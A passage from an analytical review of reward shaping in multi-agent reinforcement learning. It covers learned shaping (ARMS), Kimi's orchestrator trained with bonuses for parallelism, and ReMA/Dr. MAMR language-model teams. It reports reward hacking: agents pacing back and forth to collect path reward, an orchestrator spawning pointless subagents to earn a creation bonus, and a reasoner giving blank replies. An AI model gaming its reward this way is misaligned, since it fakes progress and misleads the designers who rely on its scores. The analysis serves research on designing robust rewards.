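Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a pathfinding task. Agents walk to assigned goals on a 20-by-20 map with obstacles on 30% of its cells, and receive a new goal whenever they reach one. A planner marks a path for each agent, and the agent earns a reward of 0.01 for every marked cell it enters. The table shows the reward that independent learners had accumulated by the end of training, averaged over ten runs. The potential-based version used the straight-line grid distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles.

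| Agents | Steps between payments | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

The advantage of ARMS was large compared with the variation between runs. It grew as rewards became rarer and disappeared when agents received a reward at every step.

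However, these agents hardly ever reached a goal. An agent could step back and forth along its path and earn the reward on half its moves, like the circling bicycle in the first section. The designer wants the agents to reach goals, so the reward for marked cells is really an auxiliary reward, and ARMS learned its rankings from it.

Abboud and Gal describe how the learned reward could reinforce this behaviour. Early in training, agents often block one another and repeat the same few movements. The reward network trains on these similar segments, so it gets little evidence about the value of anything else. The agents then adapt to its rewards and produce more similar segments. Because the agents share one policy network, a bad habit spreads to all of them at once.

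The remedy was to raise the exploration coefficient, which sets how strongly training favours random choices, from 0.023 to 0.35. The next table converts the reported rates into goals reached by the whole team in a 256-step episode. Each row compares one trained policy per setting, taken from the run with the median reward. Unlike independent learning, MAPPO uses the centralised critic described earlier.

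| Learning method | Agents | Goals at 0.023 | Goals at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| Independent | 16 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| Independent | 32 | 2.6 | 30.2 |
| MAPPO | 8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| MAPPO | 16 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| MAPPO | 32 | 1.3 | 29.7 |

More exploration clearly helped in five of the six rows, although the accumulated reward could be lower. But the best teams still reached only about one goal per agent. Two random cells on this map are about 13 moves apart, ignoring walls, so an agent with a clear path could reach several goals per episode. More exploration also makes the agents' choices more random, and so even less like those of the deterministic partners in the theorem.

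The throughput figures cover only ARMS, so they do not show whether unshaped agents reached more or fewer goals. The experiments also do not separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of the flaw in the original reward, since agents would earn reward for stepping back and forth even without a reward network. One way to separate them would be to freeze the trained network and let new agents learn from it. If the new agents also stepped back and forth, the learned reward alone would be enough to explain the failure.

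Among teams trained with more exploration, those using ARMS had fewer collisions on 50 new maps. Teams of 32 independent learners averaged 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, compared with 7.8 without shaping and 6.6 with potential-based shaping. Abboud and Gal interpret this as better coordination. But agents that step back and forth in an uncrowded spot also collect reward and avoid collisions, so comparing how many goals the teams reached on these maps would be more informative.

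### A broad claim about decentralised learning

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) tested DMARL-RSA, a system that gives each agent its own reward network. In the standard Simple Spread task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. After 5,000 episodes of 25 steps, DMARL-RSA scored −24.20, compared with −23.19 for plain independent learners and 1.92 for MAPPO. Akella concludes that learned shaping cannot overcome fundamental limits of decentralised learning and that close coordination needs centralised training.

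The scores do not support such a conclusion. According to PettingZoo's *Simple Spread* documentation, the task reward depends on the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, with a penalty of 1 for each collision. Those distances count against the team, so the highest possible score is zero. The 1.92 must therefore include the hand-written bonuses that Akella added for covering landmarks and getting close to them. Akella writes that all three methods receive these bonuses, but the table of settings lists them only for MAPPO and the independent learners, so it is unclear whether the −24.20 includes them.

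Other details make the 26-point gap hard to trust. MAPPO covered an average of 0.27 landmarks, compared with 0.89 for DMARL-RSA and 0.96 for independent learners. Akella attributes this to clever positioning that reduces total distance without covering landmarks, but does not report the distances. At the start of training, MAPPO's returns ranged from about −20 to +19 across random seeds, so at least one team started far above the final average. The reported effect size for the gap is 2.84, but the reported means and standard deviations imply about 42.

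Other studies found much smaller differences between independent and centralised training. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) trained both kinds of learner on the same task as Akella for 20 million steps, 160 times as long. Independent learners scored −132.46 and MAPPO −128.64, a gap of about 3%. These returns are on a different scale from Akella's, so only the gap is comparable. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that independent learners finished slightly below MAPPO on two related tasks, but not on this one.

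Akella's theoretical explanation is that local reward networks lack the other agents' positions, but in this task each agent's observation includes those positions. Akella also argues that agents maximising individual rewards may settle on an equilibrium that is bad for the team. That is true, but it does not rule out a learned reward that could lead them to a good one.

Learned rewards brought no visible benefit over independent learning, but only one task with three agents, one network design and three random seeds was tested. The design may be part of the reason. ARMS ties its network to the environment's reward through rankings, whereas Akella describes only joint updates of the policy and the reward network. If those updates increase the total reward, including the network's own output, the network can raise its output without improving the agents' behaviour.

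### How a learned reward can amplify a habit

The stag hunt shows what a feedback loop adds to the risks of a fixed bonus. Suppose a reward network receives only an agent's own action, and the partner hunts stag with probability $q$. Hunting stag ranks above hunting hare only if the partner joins in, so the ranking model fits these comparisons best when

$$F(\text{stag}) - F(\text{hare}) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

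where $F$ is the learned reward. At $q = 0.4$, hunting hare earns 0.41 more than hunting stag. Agents that learn from this reward hunt hare more often, which lowers $q$ for their partners, and by $q = 0.05$ the difference has grown to 2.94. If $q$ starts at 0.6, the same process leads towards stag.

A fixed bonus of 2 for hare is also harmful, but a designer can calculate its effect before training. The learned reward favours neither action when $q = 1/2$, so checking it at the start would reveal no bias. A small chance difference in early behaviour then determines which action it favours.

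More exploration limits the effect but does not reverse it. If agents choose at random in 20% of rounds, $q$ cannot fall below 0.1, and hare's advantage cannot exceed 2.20. A network that also received the partner's action could learn that hunting stag together is best, but it would need examples of both agents doing so. If each agent hunts stag 5% of the time, both do so in only one round out of 400. The agents in ARMS can observe their neighbours, so this example applies most directly to partners outside their view or effects that appear later.

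A designer could keep the equilibria unchanged by using the network's output as a potential instead of a reward. Memarian and colleagues rejected this option because the effect of potential-based shaping can fade as the agent learns, but that objection doesn't apply to potentials that keep changing with the network. Changing potentials could still lead both agents to hunt hare, since that is an equilibrium of the task itself.

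## Language models trained to work in teams

Language models can also work as a team, with one model splitting a task into parts and passing them to others as written instructions. Unlike either cook in Forced Coordination, a single language model can often do the whole task alone, so training must first teach the team to divide the work. A bonus for dividing the work is simple to write, but the models can easily exploit it.

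### An orchestrator that works alone

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of 84 works, Chenchen Zhang (2026) names the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI as the clearest public example of a trained team leader. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report on one of these models, calls the leader an orchestrator. At each stage of a task, the orchestrator can use a tool itself or create a group of subagents, each with its own subtask. The subagents work at the same time and return their results. There can be up to 100 subagents, according to the launch post on Kimi's website.

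Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, while the subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator made several attempts at each training task, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for those attempts. It then made the orchestrator more likely to repeat choices from above-average attempts and less likely to repeat choices from below-average ones.

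Early in training, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself instead of using subagents. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse and describes it as a local optimum. Working alone resembles the safe route in Boutilier's game. Delegation works better only if the orchestrator divides the task sensibly, writes clear instructions and combines the results correctly. An orchestrator that is still bad at any of these does better alone, but then it gets no practice at them.

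To encourage practice, Moonshot added two auxiliary rewards to the task reward. For a task $x$ and a solution $y$, the orchestrator learns from

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

PARL stands for Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The task reward $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the success and quality of the solution. The creation bonus $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the completion bonus $r_{\text{finish}}$ depends on the share of subtasks the subagents finish. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the two bonuses.

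The algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so even small bonuses can have a large effect. If every attempt at a hard question fails and gets the same task reward, the orchestrator learns nothing from that reward, and the bonuses alone determine which attempts it learns to repeat. The same happens when every attempt at an easy question succeeds.

### Subagents with nothing useful to do

The orchestrator can exploit the creation bonus by creating many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, a behavior the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. Moonshot added the completion bonus to prevent this.

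This example uses invented numbers to show what each bonus does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each subagent earns a creation bonus of 0.02, and the completion bonus is 0.3 times the share of subtasks finished. An orchestrator working alone is right 60% of the time. If it creates pointless subagents, it is still right 60% of the time because it does the real work itself. If it divides the task into four useful parts, its lack of practice lowers its success rate to 50%, and the subagents finish 90% of their subtasks.

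| Behaviour | Task reward only | With creation bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four useful subtasks | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Ten subtasks too vague to finish | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ten trivial subtasks | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

With the creation bonus alone, creating pointless subagents is the best choice. The completion bonus makes useful subtasks earn more than vague ones, but trivial subtasks earn even more because a subagent told to repeat a sentence, for example, will finish every time. The Kimi Team correctly writes that the completion bonus enforces feasibility, but a feasible subtask may contribute nothing to the answer.

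Moonshot also reduced both weights to zero during training, as Carroll and colleagues did with their cooking bonuses. The table's "task reward only" column then applies, and trivial subtasks lose their advantage. Useful division is now the worst choice unless practice has raised its success rate above 60%, in which case the task reward gives the orchestrator a reason to keep delegating. Otherwise, serial collapse can return.

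Fading the bonuses makes the final objective equal to the task reward, but it does not erase what the orchestrator learned on the way. In the example, an orchestrator that creates ten trivial subagents earns the same task reward as one that works alone, so the task reward gives it no reason to drop the habit. The timing matters too. If the weights fall too early, the orchestrator has had little practice, and if they fall too late, there may not be enough training left to undo what the bonuses taught. The main text of the Kimi report gives neither the weights nor the schedule. (MATE, covered earlier, avoids this choice by keeping bonuses out of the objective that decides the agent's behaviour.)

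### Counting the longest path

Moonshot also changed how it counted the cost of an attempt. Counting every step taken by every agent would give the orchestrator no credit for having subagents work at the same time. The Kimi Team instead counts critical steps, which approximate how long a user would have to wait. If an attempt has $T$ stages, then

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i s_{i,t}\right),$$

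where $C$ is the number of critical steps, $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to hand out the work and another to combine the results, and three subagents take 10, 4 and 3 steps. The run takes $2 + 10 = 12$ critical steps. The next table shows how this number changes when the same work is divided differently.

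| Steps taken by the subagents | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 3 | 12 | 19 |
| 5, 5, 4, 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 10, 2, 2, 3 | 12 | 19 |
| 10, 4, 3 and five trivial jobs of 1 step | 12 | 24 |
| 6, 6, 4, 3 | 8 | 21 |

Splitting the longest job in half shortens the run to 7 steps, while splitting the 4-step job saves no time. In the last row, each half of the longest job needs an extra step, perhaps because both subagents have to read the same document. The team does more work in total but still finishes sooner.

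A limit on critical steps pushes the orchestrator to delegate. If it did all 17 steps of the subagents' work itself, it would exceed a limit of 15, but with three subagents it would finish in 12. The Kimi post describes this limit as a bottleneck that makes working sequentially impractical. Trivial subagents do not help the orchestrator stay within the limit, so the measure removes one reason for creating them. It does not penalize them, however, since adding five would leave the count at 12.

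The training tasks also encouraged the orchestrator to delegate. Moonshot wrote prompts that required searching many independent sources, following several lines of reasoning or downloading large numbers of files. None of the prompts included an instruction to delegate, but one agent could rarely finish such a task within its limits on steps and tool calls.

### What freezing the subagents removes

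Whether the final answer is correct is an unreliable measure of each subagent's work, so training the subagents on the final reward would have reinforced some bad work and discouraged some good work. This is the same credit allocation problem as in the two cooks' kitchen, but with up to a hundred subagents. Moonshot avoided it by treating the subagents' output as part of the orchestrator's environment, like web search results.

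Freezing the subagents also stops agents from adapting to one another, which leaves the orchestrator with an ordinary single-agent problem. A frozen subagent cannot learn to appear active, demand rewards or settle on a convention with the orchestrator. Spurious parallelism is therefore a case of one learner, the orchestrator, finding an easy way to raise a measure of coordination, rather than a strategic failure between learners. The bicycle-riding agent similarly found an easy way to earn its bonus for riding towards the goal.

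The orchestrator's partners changed once during training, when Moonshot replaced the small subagents with larger ones. Starting with small subagents saved computing time, but an orchestrator used to weak subagents may divide the work more finely than strong ones need. It would then have to learn a new best response, although the subagents would not be adapting to it.

Freezing the subagents also leaves part of the credit problem unsolved. An orchestrator that creates twenty subagents gets one reward for the whole attempt, which does not show which subagents were worth creating. And if a subagent writes confusing summaries, the orchestrator can only learn to work around them.

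### Comparisons with a single agent

The Kimi Team compared the team of agents with the same model working alone on three benchmarks. BrowseComp consists of research questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch requires collecting many items of information. Moonshot designed the third benchmark itself, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team | Difference |
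|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

Much of the team's gain on BrowseComp may come from freeing up memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long search can fill that space. When the single agent could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the team. Each subagent starts with an empty memory and returns only its relevant findings, so a team gets a similar benefit automatically. The Kimi Team reasonably presents this as an advantage of teams, but it is separate from the advantage of dividing the work well.

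The team may also have used much more computation. In the BrowseComp test, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so twenty subagents created at once could take 2,000 steps in total. The main text does not include a comparison at equal total computation, which would show whether the team uses its steps better or simply has more of them.

The evidence on speed is stronger. To reach the same score on WideSearch, the team needed about a third of the single agent's time at the lowest target score and less than a quarter at the highest. According to the Kimi post, this comparison counts critical steps, the quantity that training had constrained. That is a fair measure of how long a user waits, but it doesn't capture the total cost of running the subagents.

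None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the auxiliary rewards. During training, accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel rose together. If the bonuses were fading as described, this is mild evidence that the orchestrator did not delegate only to earn them. But the limit on critical steps and the choice of training tasks also favoured delegation. To measure the effect of the bonuses, Moonshot would have to train one orchestrator without either bonus and another with only the creation bonus, keeping the tasks and the limit the same. The main text reports neither run, so it describes the two failures and Moonshot's responses but does not show how well each response worked.

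### Later rewards for orchestrators

Moonshot kept the design as its models grew. Zhang reports that K2.6, the next version, could direct up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps. Two Kimi help pages, *K2.6 Agent Swarm* and the later *Agent Swarm*, describe training the "coach" and freezing the "players". The K2.6 page lists the same three parts of the reward: the quality of the result, the parallelism achieved and the share of subtasks completed.

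Moonshot released the weights of a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (Xu Youyang, 2026), a Chinese article on the release, notes that the training data, reward models and complete training process were not all public. Outsiders can therefore test how the finished model delegates, but cannot repeat its training with a bonus removed. The same is true of K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes as a further-trained version of K3 announced in October. Less is known about OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both can run several agents in parallel, but Zhang found no statement in the companies' public materials on whether the companies train the coordination itself.

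The academic paper *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) limits the exploit in another way. It adds rewards for correct formatting, efficiency and diversity to the reward for a correct answer. Half of the diversity reward is all or nothing and depends on whether the number of simultaneous calls reaches a threshold, so creating subagents beyond the threshold earns nothing extra. The diversity reward can still make up for a wrong answer. If each half is worth 0 or 0.5, a wrong answer with the full diversity reward scores the same as a correct answer with none, before the efficiency reward is counted.

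Another option is to include cost in the reward. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator, as Moonshot does, and rewards it for performance, low cost and plans that are complete enough to carry out. The cost term lowers the reward for launching a trivial subagent. The method also tries several decisions from the same point in a task and compares the results, so the orchestrator gets feedback on individual decisions as well as whole attempts.

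*COLLATOR* (2026) makes this comparison narrower still. Its orchestrator writes a specification of the whole team, and the method changes one field, runs both versions and compares their rewards. If a team earns 0.8 with a fact-checker and 0.7 without one, the credit for including the fact-checker is 0.1. A creation bonus would have rewarded adding the fact-checker whether or not it helped. Each comparison requires an extra run, and language models vary enough between runs that a small difference may be due to chance.

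A team can also come to rely almost entirely on one member. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) trains an orchestrator to choose among several expert models, with an extra term intended to keep their use balanced. Guidance from another language model speeds up early training, and the task objective later replaces it. As a training target, balance has the same weakness as the number of subagents, since the best team for a given task may well use one expert for nearly everything.

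### When every member learns

Moonshot froze its subagents partly to avoid dividing credit among them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied what can happen when both members of a team keep learning. They started from ReMA, an existing method in which a planner and a reasoner take turns on a mathematics problem. The planner sets goals and checks progress, and the reasoner does the calculations. Both are the same neural network with different instructions. They learn from a single reward for the final answer, and training applies that reward equally to every turn.

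After training, the reasoner often returned a blank response or copied the planner's text, leaving the planner to solve the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues call such an agent lazy. They measured each turn's influence by hiding its text from the model and checking how much the probabilities for the next turn changed. The reasoner's influence rose slightly at first, then fell almost to zero as the planner's grew. On MATH500, a set of math problems, the pair scored 75.0 before training and 74.4 after it. Adding an instruction not to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6.

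This happened even though the agents take turns. One might expect training to discourage blank replies, because they give the planner less information.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the problem to how the algorithm weights turns. It divides each turn's contribution to learning by the number of turns in the attempt, to avoid favouring long conversations. Suppose two attempts begin the same way and both succeed, one after 2 turns and the other after 6. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one, so training strengthens each choice in the short attempt three times as much. Attempts with a lazy reasoner had fewer turns early in training, which would give them an advantage.

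The argument is weaker for failed attempts, because the same division makes the shorter attempt's penalty three times larger, not smaller as Zhang, Li and colleagues write. If short and long attempts are equally likely to succeed, the larger penalties for short failures cancel the larger rewards for short successes on average. The weighting therefore favours short attempts only when they already tend to earn above-average rewards.

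The shared reward may explain more. If the planner writes out a full solution and the reasoner returns a blank response, the answer is still correct, so training reinforces the blank response along with the solution. The reasoner is also unlikely to introduce a new mistake if it copies the planner. The defender on the football team in the first section had the same problem.

The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It stops dividing by the number of turns. It adds a reward for influence, which averages the effect of similar turns across many attempts so that the result does not depend on one wording. (As printed, the formula gives a negative score to a turn that makes the next one more likely, so the program presumably reverses the sign.) Finally, it lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, because longer conversations give it more chances to build on its own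 mistakes.

The method rewards a restart by comparing the probability of the final answer with and without the discarded work. Suppose the answer is correct and has a probability of 0.4 when the model can see the discarded work and 0.6 when it cannot. Discarding the work helped, so the restart earns 1. If the answer is wrong, the restart earns −1 for the same increase in probability.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and tested them on sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the two larger sizes' average scores on seven of these sets. The single agent learned only from the final answer.

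| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Trained single agent | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Pair trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

ReMA improved the pair's average despite the small drop on MATH500, but a single trained agent did even better. Dr. MAMR beat the single agent in 12 of the 14 comparisons. It also kept learning steadily, whereas the reward of the ReMA pair with 7 billion parameters dropped to zero after about 150 training steps.

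The researchers removed the changes one at a time from the 7-billion-parameter model to find out which mattered. On four of the problem sets, the full method averaged 50.0. The average fell to 47.2 without restarts, 45.0 with the division by turns put back and 43.6 without the influence reward. Some of these sets are small, and on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the largest drop amounts to two problems. The ranking of the three changes by importance is therefore uncertain, though every removal lowered the score on all four sets.

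The influence reward has the same loophole as the one Jaques and colleagues tested in Cleanup and Harvest. A misleading reply can change the planner's next turn as much as a helpful one. The reward for the final answer discourages misleading replies, but it goes equally to every turn, so a misleading reply that the planner later corrects can still earn both rewards.

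## How the cases compare and how to test a reward on the whole team

No single test would have caught the faults in all seven cases. For each case, the table lists the main fault, which of the three effects caused it and what exposes it. The fourth column shows whether someone could have noticed the fault by following only one agent's behaviour and returns during training, without changing its partners.

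| Case | Who earns a reward for what | Effect | Visible in one agent? | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-state game | Both agents, for entering certain states | Fixed bonuses changed the equilibria; potentials changed which one the agents reached | No | Adding up bonuses along each route; many repeated runs |
| Two cooks | The acting cook, for each ingredient in the pot | The supplier never learned its part | Only the bonus for invalid soup | Moving credit between the cooks with the total fixed |
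| Separately trained partners | Each team, for the steps its own designer chose | Perhaps equilibrium selection, but no experiment isolated it | No | Cross-play |
| Rewards for others' outcomes | An agent, for a partner's payoff or a user's options | Best responses and equilibria changed | A lone altruist's loss, but not a bystander's | Selfish partners; added bystanders |
| Payments | A worker, for an act that benefits the payer | Equilibria changed while the payments lasted | Yes, in the worker's return | Comparison with independent learners |
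| Learned shaping | Each agent, for steps typical of highly ranked segments | Agents settled into a useless habit, perhaps partly because of the original reward | Yes | Counting the goals reached |
| Language-model teams | The orchestrator, for creating subagents and for finished subtasks | The orchestrator's best policy changed | Yes | Checking what each subagent contributed |

In the last three rows, watching one agent would have been enough to catch the fault. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, claims that single-agent evaluations cannot predict dynamics such as collusion and cascading errors. For auxiliary rewards, the table supports the weaker claim that single-agent checks catch some faults and miss others completely.

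### Why the partners belong in the test

The argument for testing a reward on the whole team has three steps:

1. An agent's best response depends on what the other agents do.
2. A reward changes what the agent that receives it does.
3. A reward for one agent can therefore change what is best for the others, so the same reward can be sound with some partners and harmful with others.

In the stag hunt, Boutilier's game and Forced Coordination, an agent's best action depends on what its partner does. But a selfish agent in the prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting whatever its partner does, and the promise that never has to be paid works by giving each hunter an action that is best whatever the other does. Designers add rewards to change behaviour, and even potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the equilibria, changes what agents try early in training.

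An altruism bonus with a large enough weight makes cooperation stable between two altruists but leaves a lone altruist open to exploitation. A designer who tested only pairs of altruists would miss the exploitation, and reading the reward's code would not show which result to expect.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011; first published in 2002) describes a traffic example in which a test with one traveller gives the wrong answer. Two highways connect two towns, and both get slower as more people use them. Builders add a short link between the highways. For a single traveller, the link cuts the cost of the trip from 61 to 31. For six travellers who each choose the lowest-cost route for themselves, it raises the cost from 83 to 92 each.

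Something similar can happen when the agents want the same thing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained two language models to make way for emergency vehicles. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each rule works among drivers who share it. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained models failed in 31 of 40. The training used examples instead of rewards, and the researchers chose conventions that clash, so the result shows how bad a mismatch can be but not how common it is.

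We also can't tell from the argument how common such failures are. In Cramped Room, agents scored almost the same with partners they hadn't trained with as with their own, and Wolski and colleagues found that scores hardly dropped when partners came from a different version of the training program. For some tasks, testing with other partners will only confirm what the designer already knew.

### Would a shared reward or a high score be enough?

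Giving every agent the same team reward would remove only part of the problem. No agent could gain at the team's expense, and it would no longer matter which cook received a bonus. But Boutilier's agents already shared a reward, and without shaping they often missed the best equilibrium. The bonus for catching hares also misleads agents that learn from a team reward. Two teams that each share a reward can still learn incompatible conventions, and the reward doesn't include a bystander's losses.

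A shared reward also has the noise problem described in the first section. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose agents act in a fixed order and receive one reward at the end, as many groups of language models do. In a simple test with 16 agents, the shared signal's squared error was 30 times that of the paper's method, which estimates what each agent contributed.

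A designer could also skip the analysis, train agents on several candidate rewards and keep the one with the highest task return. Urgun and Gungor make their final choice this way. It is a good rule because it penalises any fault that lowers the return, including faults that nobody understands. But the return comes from particular training runs with particular partners, and it includes only what the task reward measures.

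The choice of random seeds can decide which reward wins. After each search, Urgun and Gungor retrained with the winning reward on a second seed and accepted it only if its average over both seeds beat that of the starting reward. In the foraging task, two of the three winning rewards failed this check. Yet over five new seeds, those two rewards averaged 0.742 and 0.747, compared with 0.664 for the starting reward. These differences are well within the variation between runs, so two seeds were too few to accept or reject the rewards with confidence.

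A high return can also hide a fault. Groups in Harvest scored very well when one agent never learned to collect apples, and an assistant can serve its user well while blocking someone else's way. The return also doesn't show why a reward failed, so it is of little help in deciding what to try next.

Analysing a reward before training on it can also save time. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, compared rewards for teams of simulated rovers by visualising the rewards' properties. In the harder of two settings, this method identified good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations did.

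### Rewarding each agent for what it adds

A useful property to check is whether an agent can raise its own reward only by helping the team. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if, whenever one agent changes its behaviour alone, its private reward rises exactly when the team reward rises. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this as a matter of degree. Let $z$ and $z'$ be two joint actions that differ only in agent $i$'s choice, $g_i$ the agent's private reward and $G$ the team reward. For a finite set of such pairs, the agent's factoredness is

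$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(z,z')} u\Big[\big(g_i(z)-g_i(z')\big)\big(G(z)-G(z')\big)\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $u$ is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. Factoredness is thus the share of one-agent changes that move the private reward and the team reward in the same direction.

Suppose ten drivers travel to the same town. The ring road always takes 10 minutes, and the bridge takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If every driver cares only about its own time, all ten can end up on the bridge. Each then takes 10 minutes and would gain nothing by switching to the ring road. The total is 100 minutes, the same as if the bridge did not exist. (Nine drivers on the bridge and one on the ring road is also an equilibrium, with a total of 91.)

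With $k$ drivers on the bridge, the total is

$$k^2 + 10(10-k).$$

The best value of $k$ is 5, which gives $25 + 50 = 75$ minutes. The next table shows why selfish drivers don't reach it. Each row gives the minutes saved when one driver moves from the ring road to the bridge.

| Drivers already on the bridge | Saved by the driver | Saved by the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
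| 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | −7 |
| 9 | 0 | −9 |

Now charge each driver for the time it adds to the total. On the ring road that is 10 minutes. On the bridge it is

$$k^2 - (k-1)^2 = 2k - 1,$$

which consists of the driver's own $k$ minutes and one minute of delay for each of the other $k-1$ drivers. The fifth driver on the bridge pays 9, less than the 10 for the ring road. A sixth would pay 11 and therefore stays away. Five drivers on the bridge is the only pure equilibrium, and the total is the optimal 75 minutes.

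The charge is an example of a difference reward, which is the team reward minus what the team would have earned without the agent:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

Wolpert and Tumer call their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film. It is factored because agent $i$'s actions do not affect $G(z_{-i})$, so when agent $i$ alone changes its action, $D_i$ and $G$ change by the same amount.

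A team reward is also perfectly factored, but it is harder to learn from. Under the difference reward, a driver on the ring road always gets a penalty of 10 minutes. If each driver were penalized by the team's total instead, the penalty for the same choice would range from 75 to 100 minutes, depending on what the other nine did. The 2022 paper defines learnability as how sensitive an agent's reward is to its own actions compared with those of others. In the terminology of *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an earlier work by Wolpert and Tumer, a reward that depended only on the agent's own action would be perfectly learnable. But such a reward would set a fixed penalty for using the bridge, which could not be right both when the bridge is empty and when it is full.

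Factoredness is an average, so it may not show where a reward goes wrong. If the other nine drivers choose at random, a selfish driver's factoredness is 50%. Its private reward always favors the choice that is better for the group when up to four drivers are on the bridge, but always favors the worse choice when there are five to eight, and those are the situations that take the group past the optimum.

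The foraging bonus that Urgun and Gungor repaired has the same defect. Suppose two pieces of food lie on a line, at positions 0 and 5, and the agents stand at 2 and 8. They must meet at the same food to collect it, so the relevant distance is that of the farther agent to the food both can reach soonest:

$$D^{\text{joint}} = \min_f \max_i D_i(f).$$

Here the team's distance is 3, for the food at position 5. A bonus for approaching the nearest food rewards the first agent for moving from 2 to 1, which raises that distance to 4.

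A perfectly factored reward does not ensure a good result. In the stag hunt, an agent whose partner hunts hare earns a difference reward of 3 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag, so both hunting hare is still an equilibrium. Wolpert and Tumer write that a factored system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons, in the sense that the best joint behaviour is always an equilibrium. The agents may still settle on a different equilibrium.

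In tasks with many steps, an agent's action also changes what others do later. Wolpert and Tumer's theorem then requires removing everything the action affects, and designers can usually only estimate what that includes. Wolpert and Tumer used a crude estimate for network traffic, but the per-packet cost of ordinary shortest-path routing was still up to 32% higher than that of routers trained on the resulting rewards. Devlin and Kudenko note that this approach requires knowledge of the reward function or the joint action, which is often unavailable, whereas potential-based shaping requires neither.

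For the two cooks, a difference reward would solve only part of the problem. The soup needs both the supplier and the cook, so each would earn the full 20 for a delivery. These credits add up to 40, twice the team reward, so they are not shares of a fixed sum, but this does not harm learning. Before the first delivery, though, both cooks would earn zero, so the difference reward would give the supplier no additional reason to pass an onion. The designer would still have to reward an earlier event, such as a useful placement, and give both cooks credit for it. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines difference rewards, which can separate the agents' contributions, with potentials, which can guide agents before the first success.

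Removing an agent makes less sense in a chain of language models, because the next model may have nothing to work on. Deshmukh and colleagues instead compare the expected team reward after an agent's actual action with the average over the actions it might have taken, accounting for how later agents would respond. To avoid rerunning the team for every comparison, they fit a simple model in which each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the team reward. On science questions, their method had 17% less training regret, a measure of lost reward, than the best comparable method. On programming tasks, it had 61% less than a method that gives every agent the same credit.

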